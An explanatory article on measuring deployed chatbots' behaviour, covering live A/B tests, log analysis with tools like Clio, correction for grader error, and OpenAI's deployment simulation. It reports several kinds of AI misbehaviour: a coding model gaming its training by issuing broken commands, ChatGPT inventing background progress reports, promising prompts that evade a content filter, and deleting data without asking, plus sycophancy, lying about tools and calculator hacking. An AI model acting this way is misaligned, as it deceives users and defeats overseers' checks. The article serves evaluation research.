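The team randomised users but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent. The 28% gain would remain significant unless the variance were nine times larger than they assumed, but the 9.7% gain (p = 0.034) would lose significance if the variance were only 17% larger. If users sent five prompts each, a correlation of about 0.04 between one person's hearts would produce that increase, and some people surely give hearts far more freely than others. By the rule of thumb, detecting an effect that small takes about 1.8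 million prompts per group, even if the prompts are independent. The moderate version may well have earned more hearts, but this test is weak evidence that it did.

The heart-prediction model forecast the results of live tests well. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained for hearts, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. A developer could use such a score to screen out models that users will like less, though Han and colleagues advise against using it alone.

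### Chai and the choice of metric

Chai ran its experiments a little earlier, on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is now obsolete. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message and a small reward model selected one, so Chai did not use reinforcement learning. The experiments are still useful because Chai compared several goals for the reward model on the same platform.

Irvine and colleagues usually tested reward models in two stages. They first tracked random groups of users for 12 hours and compared the average length of their conversations. If a reward model beat the previous best, they tested its effect on retention over 30 days, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. One 30-day test compared a chatbot that had no reward model with chatbots whose reward models had one of three goals, which were that the user would continue the conversation, that the user would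 not ask for a new reply, or a combination of the two.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The first model had much longer conversations than the other two but retained the fewest users. If Chai had relied only on its 12-hour measure, it would have picked the wrong model for its commercial goal. The paper reads like a draft and still has an "X" in place of some results, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. However, the retention gaps are large compared with the stated margins of about 4.5 points.

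Chai also deliberately slowed its chatbot. One extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. Live tests of language models often compare versions that run at different speeds, so their results mix users' reactions to speed with their reactions to the answers.

### Other live tests from 2025 and 2026

Several companies have published results since. Meta trained a model on past clicks to rewrite advertisements and compared it with one that imitated selected examples (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) tested a model on an e-commerce service. The company behind the code editor Cursor updates its coding model from users' reactions as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

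| Test | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 34,849 advertisers, 10 weeks | Clicks per view +6.7% (p = 0.0296); ad versions created +18.5% |
| Nie and colleagues | 8 releases, 7 days each, usually 10% of traffic per group | 7 of 8 positive; best results +8.8% breadth and +19.4% depth |
| *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* | 10% of traffic, 2 weeks | Sales value +5.07%; conversation turns +2.54%; active users +1.99% |
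| Jackson and colleagues | Size and duration not given | Code edits that users kept +2.28%; dissatisfied replies −3.13%; delay −10.3% |

Companies choose which tests to publish, so a table like this one overstates how often new models succeed. Nie and colleagues are unusual in also describing a failure. Their twelfth version's replies beat its predecessor's 70.7% of the time when scored by the reward model trained on user conversations, but in the live test the new version gained 0.05% in breadth and lost 2.9% in depth. This is the over-optimisation shown in Gao's curves. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

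Their depth metric is flawed, however, because the new model can change which users are counted. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages, counted over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement among only the users who engaged at all. Suppose 100 users in each group send 20 messages each whichever model they get, and the new model attracts 20 more people who send five each. Average depth falls from 20 messages to 17.5, although nobody wrote less. Random assignment protects comparisons between whole groups, but that protection is lost when the depth metric excludes users who didn't engage.

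An A/B test also measures the combined effect of every difference between the two versions. The e-commerce test compared a specially trained Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-V3, a different model from a different company, so it cannot show that the training method caused its gains. Part of Cursor's improvement may come from the shorter delay. In one release, Meta's character chatbots gained 1.7% in breadth from the ability to make pictures on request. To isolate the effect of one choice, a developer has to hold the rest fixed. Nie's team did this by training two models from the same starting point and data with different reinforcement-learning algorithms, and one model beat the other by 1.52% in breadth.

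Giving the new model to every advertiser might bring a smaller gain than the 6.7% found in the advertising test, because advertisers on Facebook compete for the same viewers. Those who used the new model in the test may have won some of their clicks from advertisers in the other group.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make it harder for a model to game its reward unnoticed, because people who are trying to finish their work notice when it fails. Their experience with Cursor's model partly supports this. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training discarded those examples. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The team noticed the second problem when the rate of edits fell steeply. People chatting for company have less to check than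 people coding, and in Meta's test the version that said goodbye most often earned the most hearts.

### What randomisation identifies

Let Y be the metric the developer logs, and let Y(new) and Y(old) be the values it would take for the same user with each model. Nobody can observe both for one person. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so that

E[Y | new model] − E[Y | old model] = E[Y(new) − Y(old)]

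The left side is the difference between the groups, and the right side is the average effect of the new model on Y. The result is strong because it needs no theory of why people give thumbs-up or come back. The same equation would hold for any other quantity the developer recorded, such as whether the answer was true. Otherwise, the developer must assume that Y and the quantity it stands for still rise and fall together under the new model. That assumption is least safe for a model trained to raise Y, for the same reason that a rising reward is weak evidence.

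Suppose that out of every 100 customers, 60 gave a shop's old assistant five stars, and 54 of those had their problem solved. With the new assistant, 66 give five stars, but only 50 of those have their problem solved. The other 16 have a promise that the shop will not keep. The test correctly measures a gain of six percentage points in five-star ratings, but the shop would be wrong to conclude that the new assistant is better. A larger sample would not correct this error, which comes from treating the ratings as a measure of solved problems. The results of OpenAI's live test favoured the faulty GPT-4o update in the same way, because none of the test's metrics tracked sycophancy closely enough.

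Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem. Advertisers want purchases, but purchases are so rare that the data are too noisy for training, so the team trained and judged the model on clicks. The shop can do better because its accounts department already records disputed refunds. If it links those records to the two groups and waits a few weeks before deciding, Y will include the broken promises.

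## Analysing logs of real conversations

The shop's accounts department records disputed refunds, but most faults, such as giving the wrong opening hours or answering a worried customer coldly, appear only in the text of the conversation. Developers therefore sample production traffic, meaning users' conversations with a deployed model, and estimate how often each fault occurs. Reading logs can reveal faults that users liked, which counting thumbs-up ratings cannot, but only if the reader recognises the fault.

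### From a conversation to a count

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and users would object to people reading theirs, so companies have models do most of the reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude chatbot.

The analyst starts by choosing what to sample at random. A random sample of messages gives the most weight to the heaviest users, while a random sample of users gives a one-time visitor the same weight as a daily one. Analysts also can't study every conversation. For example, Clio's published results leave out business customers, so they would not include conversations with a shop's assistant that ran on Claude.

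A model then answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. The system turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups by assigning each one to the nearest of k centres, moving every centre to the middle of its group, then repeating both steps. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary for it. In the shop's logs, one group might be "customers returning opened electronics", and an analyst could compare groups by how often the assistant promised a refund.

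Clio protects privacy at four stages. Anthropic instructs the model to omit private details from the description of each conversation and from the summary of each cluster. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. When Anthropic checked the output for 5,000 conversations, it found no private data in the clusters. This result does not guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from such summaries.

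Removing personal details can also distort the measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that its own de-identification caused some of the rise. This could happen when the software deletes a name from the question but not from the answer, and the grader, the model that labels outputs for faults, then labels the name as invented.

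Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The test shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, which is easier than judging the quality of the answers.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated each problem in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and Clio clustered descriptions of what that model found. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared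 in 0.076% of conversations. Rates of moderate or severe problems ranged from about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle to under 1% in those about software development.

The team checked both models against human labels. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered, and more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. Being within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a grader that always answered "mild" would meet it for everything except the severe cases.

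In the last step, people read what the models have flagged. At Anthropic, a few authorised staff can open the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. For these safety investigations, the company switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

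Clustering can also show where other graders make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each cluster with another model's rating of how concerning it was. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), but the classifiers often flagged harmless job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The team treated the other model's ratings as the truth, but those could be wrong too, so staff still have to read the cases where the two disagree to work out which model made the mistake.

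### What the grader is asked to judge

"Was this a good answer?" combines several questions that need different evidence. The table separates them for the shop's assistant.

| Property | Question for the grader | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Is each claim true? | A reliable, up-to-date source | The shop's actual returns policy |
| Confidence against accuracy | Are claims that sound certain nearly always true? | Correctness labels for many claims, sorted by wording | "You will definitely get your money back" |
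| Compliance with policy | Does the output break the developer's rules? | The rules | A refund that no member of staff approved |
| User reaction | Is the user satisfied, annoyed or gone? | The user's later messages or rating | Five stars |

The reply "I think you can return opened headphones, but please check with our staff" is wrong, but it expresses suitable doubt and promises nothing. "Your refund is confirmed" is also wrong, as well as overconfident and against the rules, but it delights the customer. Averaging the scores for accuracy, calibration, rule compliance and customer satisfaction could rank the second reply above the first.

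Stated confidence is the property people most often confuse with correctness. Assistants rarely give percentages, so a grader checking their calibration has to sort their claims by wording into bands such as "certain", "probable" and "unsure", then compare the confidence expressed in each band with the share of its claims that are true. If 900 of 1,000 claims the assistant states flatly are true, customers who treat such claims as certain will be wrong one time in ten.

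*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes two ChatGPT conversations that show the difference. In one, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different, much weaker earthquake, repeated the answer when the user questioned it, and said there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. Out-of-date sources explain the factual error, but ChatGPT should have been less confident, because the user's objections were a good reason to ask when and where the shaking had happened.

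In the other conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly guaranteed that its prompts would get past another company's content filter, but they failed. A grader could have marked the guarantees as overconfident before anyone tried the prompts, because ChatGPT had no control over the filter. Graders can sometimes judge whether a model is overconfident from the information available to the model, without knowing the outcome.

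### Counting claims or counting answers

A model's measured improvement can depend on whether the analyst counts errors per claim or per response. OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, using de-identified conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

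If each of n claims has probability e of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one is

1 − (1 − e)^n

Suppose the old model makes 10 claims per answer and 10% of them are false. Then 65% of its answers contain an error. OpenAI's 23% could refer to a rise in correct claims or a fall in false ones. If it means a fall, 7.7% of the new model's claims are false. If the new model also makes about 12.5 claims per answer, 63% of its answers contain an error, a relative drop of 3%.

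In this illustration, the average number of false claims per answer drops only from 1.0 to 0.96. Someone who looks up one fact in a long answer benefits from the better accuracy per claim, but someone who forwards the whole answer is almost as likely as before to pass on a mistake. A model could also improve its accuracy per claim by adding easy, true sentences without correcting anything, so developers should report accuracy per claim, false claims per answer and the number of claims.

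OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to errors, so the results do not show how often GPT-5.5 is wrong in ordinary use. The results also cover only the kinds of error that some user noticed and flagged.

### Searching where users become unhappy

Most users never flag anything, but their messages may show that something went wrong. Sheahan, a researcher at OpenAI, used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The search covered only users whose settings allowed it. The models then checked whether ChatGPT had caused the change, quoted the evidence and explained what had gone wrong. They clustered these explanations to find recurring problems. OpenAI used mood only to choose which conversations to examine more closely, not as something to optimise.

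Sheahan found that conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Some of the cases would have been hard to find any other way. One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. Without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The code looked reasonable until the user ran it, lost the data and came back to complain. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. A single offer to continue would have been harmless, but in a third conversation ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies with the same one.

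The method also catches some problems by luck. One user asked ChatGPT to polish increasingly desperate messages asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The reading model flagged the conversation only because it wrongly attributed the distress in those messages to the user, so it would have missed a scammer whose messages were calm.

Stronger models were better graders. OpenAI built a test from real conversations and deliberate attacks, with more problems in it than ordinary traffic contains, and had human experts rate how serious each problem was. GPT-5 judged severity more accurately and had a higher F1 score than o3, which did better on both measures than o1, a model from about a year earlier. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The F1 scores would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because precision falls when real problems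 are rarer, even if the grader is just as good.

Sheahan's method also detected known differences between models from conversation text alone. For example, it found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. This shows that the method responds to real differences, though users had already complained about these differences or OpenAI had announced them.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsens are worth checking because they have twice the usual rate of violations, but most violations occur in other conversations. Suppose mood worsens in one conversation in ten. If those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for 20/(20 + 90), or 18%, of all conversations with one. A developer who reviewed only those conversations would miss the other 82%, even after catching every violation in the ones they read.

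### The user who is pleased and misled

A search that starts from users' unhappiness will miss the customer who received a false promise about the headphones, because that customer was happy throughout the chat. Sheahan reports that the models that read the conversations sometimes found problems users seemed unable to perceive, but these were in conversations where the mood had worsened for some reason.

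Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate how often conversations fail without the user showing any sign of it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their data. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557 conversations. The user gave a clear sign of trouble in only 12% of these and no sign in 79%, while the remaining 9% were mixed. They call one common type the "confidence trap". *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines this as a failure in which the model states wrong information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it, so the conversation looks successful.

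In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so no later message could contain a complaint. The share of invisible failures is 79% overall but 50% among longer conversations. Many users who didn't complain may have noticed the fault and left, rather than been misled. The study also covers outdated models. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, including GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

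The study's evidence for its labels is also weaker than it first appears. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of failure labels when both read a short list of signals that models had extracted from the conversation, but on only 86% when they read the conversation itself. Two graders who read the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. The study is good evidence that complaints miss many failures, but the exact share remains uncertain.

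For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. By itself, this result might mean only that people like direct answers to personal questions.

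In some conversations, the text suggested that harm had actually occurred. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, they did not recognise the harm, and the share of thumbs-up was again above average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, because many of them said they regretted it.

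These are correlations among people who chose to leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern is still what we would expect if users' reactions don't reveal successful deception, which is a strong reason not to use ratings or mood as the only filter. A developer also needs a random sample that includes satisfied users, and a grader that checks the claims themselves.

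### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

When a fault is rare, graders' mistakes can outnumber the real cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation systems either treat the grader's labels as correct or adjust them by rules of thumb. A better way to correct the labels is a calculation that takes three lines of algebra.

Let θ be the true share of outputs with the fault. Recall is the share of faulty outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of faultless outputs that it leaves alone. Flags come from both groups:

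flagged rate = recall × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

flagged rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The correction works only if recall and specificity add up to more than 1, which means the grader does better than chance.

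Suppose the shop's assistant threatens a customer in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader has 98% recall and 99.9% specificity. It flags 9.8 of the 10 threats. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,990 harmless replies, which is about 100. The shop therefore sees about 110 flags per 100,000 replies, and 91% of them are false. Taking the flags at face value would make the assistant look eleven times worse than it is. The formula recovers the right answer:

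(0.001098 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001

The formula works only if the shop knows the specificity very precisely. If the shop used 99.89% instead of 99.9%, the formula would give a true rate slightly below zero. At 99.95%, it would give about 61 per 100,000.

The shop can estimate recall and specificity by having people label some outputs and comparing their labels with the grader's. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

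[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)²·s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ²·r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate among n graded outputs, r is recall, s is specificity, and people have labelled m₀ faultless and m₁ faulty outputs. For common faults, a small labelled set is enough. Lee's team simulated a grader that recognised 90% of correct answers and only 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw scores almost never did.

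For the threats, the middle term makes the estimate too imprecise to be useful. With 1,000 labelled harmless replies, the standard error is about 100 per 100,000, ten times the rate the shop wants to measure. Reducing it to 5 per 100,000 would take about 417,000 labelled harmless replies.

It is much cheaper to have people read the flags. If staff check 1,000 of them and find that 89 are real threats, precision is 8.9%, and

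true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

gives 10 per 100,000, with a margin of about 2 if the recall figure is right. Collecting 1,000 flags means grading about 910,000 replies, but the grader does that part. Recall is harder to check, because it depends on threats that the grader missed and nobody has read. A developer can test the grader on known threats, but those may be easier to spot than the ones in live traffic.

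A comparison of two models can mislead if the grader's error rates differ between them, and more traffic does not fix this. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a new model whose outputs are acceptable 65% of the time, up from 63% for the old model. The grader passes 90% of the old model's acceptable outputs but only 87% of the new model's, and it correctly rejects 95% of bad outputs from either. The old model then scores 58.55% and the new one 58.30%, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. The error can also make the new model look better than it is. If a developer trains a model against a reward model that resembles the grader, training may favour the faults that the grader overlooks.

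The correction therefore needs separate human labels for each model. The labelled set can have a different fault rate from live traffic, which helps because developers usually fill such sets with difficult cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that every report state whether its rates are raw or corrected, how people labelled the calibration set, what the intervals cover, and the grader's estimated recall and specificity.

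### Estimating how many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT conversations showed signs of three problems related to users' mental health. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users, the approximate figure that Sharma and colleagues cite.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
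|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The share of users is the better figure for estimating how many people might need help, while the share of messages shows how much of the model's work involves such conversations. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

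At 0.01% of messages, psychosis and mania are as rare as the threats in the shop example. If OpenAI's figure is a raw flagged rate, a detector with 99.99% specificity could produce all of it by wrongly flagging messages from healthy users. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It calls the numbers initial estimates that may change materially, and the announcement gives no recall or specificity, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

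OpenAI also reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether model responses to serious mental health situations were desirable. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses, but did not check whether the users behind the prevalence estimates were really in distress. Two people who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would agree half the time, so the clinicians' agreement is moderate. This also limits how well anyone can validate an automated grader of responses, because a grader that matched one expert perfectly would still disagree with another about a quarter of the time.

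The clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's estimates from production traffic show larger falls of 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. These estimates compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, so the two sets of figures do not conflict. The clinicians' result is the stronger evidence of improvement, because OpenAI used the same written definitions of good behaviour to train the model and to measure its progress in traffic.

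Changes in an estimated rate over time can be more reliable than the rate itself. If a detector makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rate every month, its false flags add a nearly constant amount to each estimate, so a real rise is still visible. This requires the developer to keep the detector and its definitions fixed. OpenAI warns that it will keep revising both, so later estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones.

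## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A log can reveal a fault only after the faulty model has reached users. To find faults earlier, a developer can take real conversations between users and the current model, delete the model's last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one, which no user sees. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses this method, which they call deployment simulation, and how well the results predict a model's behaviour after release.

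### From an old conversation to a forecast

The developer starts by picking user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message.

The new model then answers each of these openings, in conditions as close to the live service as the developer can make them. One of the shop's openings might contain a customer's question about returning headphones, the old assistant's refusal and the customer's complaint. If the new assistant has learned to give in to complaints, it will promise a refund here, and the shop will discover this in testing, before the assistant makes such a promise to a real customer.

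Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault not yet on the list of known faults. The developer adds any that turn up, settles on a grader for each fault and counts the replies it flags. If the graders flag 30 false promises in 100,000 replayed replies, the developer forecasts the same rate after release.

Once the model is live, the developer runs the same graders on its real conversations and compares the results with the forecast. The developer checks whether any new kind of fault appeared that was not on the list, whether the rate of each known fault moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rate was to the observed one.

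Using the same graders before and after release can hide the graders' mistakes, because the forecast and the observed rate both count only what the graders flag. If the graders miss half of all false promises, both figures will be half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate.

The replay also stops after one reply, with no user response, so the method can't measure satisfaction or retention. The earlier replies in each opening come from the old model, so the new one may be answering a message it would never have received. For example, the user would not have complained to an assistant that promised the refund immediately. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not improve meaningfully.

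### The conversations and the faults

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models.

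The team left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's employees, business customers, programmers using the API and users of its coding agent, Codex. The main results therefore apply to consumers' text chats, and not, for example, to a support assistant that a shop built on the API. Outsiders cannot see these conversations, but *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public ones as a substitute.

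The graders looked for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, extremism and unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine include inventing tool results, claiming to work in the background and hiding uncertainty. They refine categories that Williams, Raymond and Carroll used in OpenAI's "production evaluations" of December 2025. For these nine, the graders also read the model's reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. For example, "fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates that it is not.

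None of the 20 categories covers flattery in general, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The closest categories are encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant and reinforcing a user's delusions.

### Predicting which faults will grow

The team compared the simulation with the "Challenging Prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, which are real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts test whether a model can fail, but they don't measure how often it will. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi prefers estimates based on ordinary traffic because he cares more about whether hateful statements are rare in practice than about whether someone can trick a model into making one.

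The hard prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories, which over three releases gives 27 cases in which a fault could become more or less common. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

This result favours the simulation, but less strongly than the score of 12 to 7 suggests. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which the team fixed before seeing the outcomes; the other nine are retrospective. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any of the extremism prompts, so they showed no change, which the team counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the remaining 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less,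 both did about as well as chance, with the simulation right 8 times and the hard prompts 9.

A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, only which changes the simulation forecasts. According to the paper's rounded figures, the simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 of the 27 cases, and the live rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those 12. A forecast of a large change in harmful content is therefore a good reason to investigate before launch.

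### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across all 20 categories and three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

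The correlation overstates how well the simulation predicts, because some faults are always far more common than others. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both hid uncertainty in about 245 of every 100,000 turns and produced extremist content in fewer than five. Any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will therefore correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

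The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, all per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
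| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, forecasting almost exactly how often GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools, which was three times as often as GPT-5.2. For emotional reliance, it forecast a small fall, but the rate more than doubled. Its forecast for reinforcing delusions was also too low (3.1 against an actual rate of 5.2). In both of these categories, using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been slightly more accurate, so the study gives no reason to trust the method for the faults most like sycophancy.

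The forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 harmful-content categories. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety test, because a developer may launch a model that it would have held back if it had known the true rate.

### The preregistered tests

Before GPT-5.4's release, the team publicly registered its forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests so it could not choose a favourable analysis later. It predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than two simpler methods. One assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, and the other converted results on hard prompts into rates.

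To score a forecast rate p against K cases among N real turns, the team used

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. For each category, the team subtracted the simpler method's loss from the simulation's, and averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore recomputes the average for every possible combination of signs on the differences, about a million for 20 categories. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average does.

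The team ran the tests on three versions of the analysis.

| Version | Made when | p against unchanged rates | p against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected analysis | After the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team revised its forecasts in April after making the simulation more realistic. It had not yet looked at the outcomes, so it could not have fitted the forecasts to them, but GPT-5.4 had already been live for weeks. In its shorter account, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the revision. Only the March forecasts could have informed the launch, and they did not significantly beat either alternative.

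After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had miscalculated the rates from hard prompts and had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better. In the corrected analysis, the simulation came closer than unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was higher, so the study does not support the first prediction.

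The p-value for the comparison with hard prompts remains just below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating the result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The hard-prompt method was also a weak baseline. The team had fitted its line for each category to only three earlier models, on logarithmic scales. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 11.4.

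The simulation failed to beat a forecast of unchanged rates partly because of the choice of score. The loss gives much more weight to common faults, so forecasting 127 fabricated facts instead of 322 adds about 40 times as much to the loss as forecasting 1.3 cases of extremism instead of 4.6, although the second forecast is further off in proportion. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would do better on average than the forecast of unchanged rates. But registration is meant to prevent dropping a category after seeing the result, and dropping "lying about tools", where the simulation did best, would make its result much worse.

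Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so it is hard to predict them more accurately than by assuming no change. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in eight. This comparison somewhat favors the simulation, because it includes only cases in which assuming no change must be wrong. Still, of the two methods, only the simulation can predict that a rate will change.

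### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Suppose a customer asks how much they will get back for returning £80 headphones after a 15% fee. The assistant types the sum into its browser tool, gets £68 and presents the answer as the result of a web search. The amount is correct, but the customer may think the assistant has checked the shop's rules. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developer wanted.

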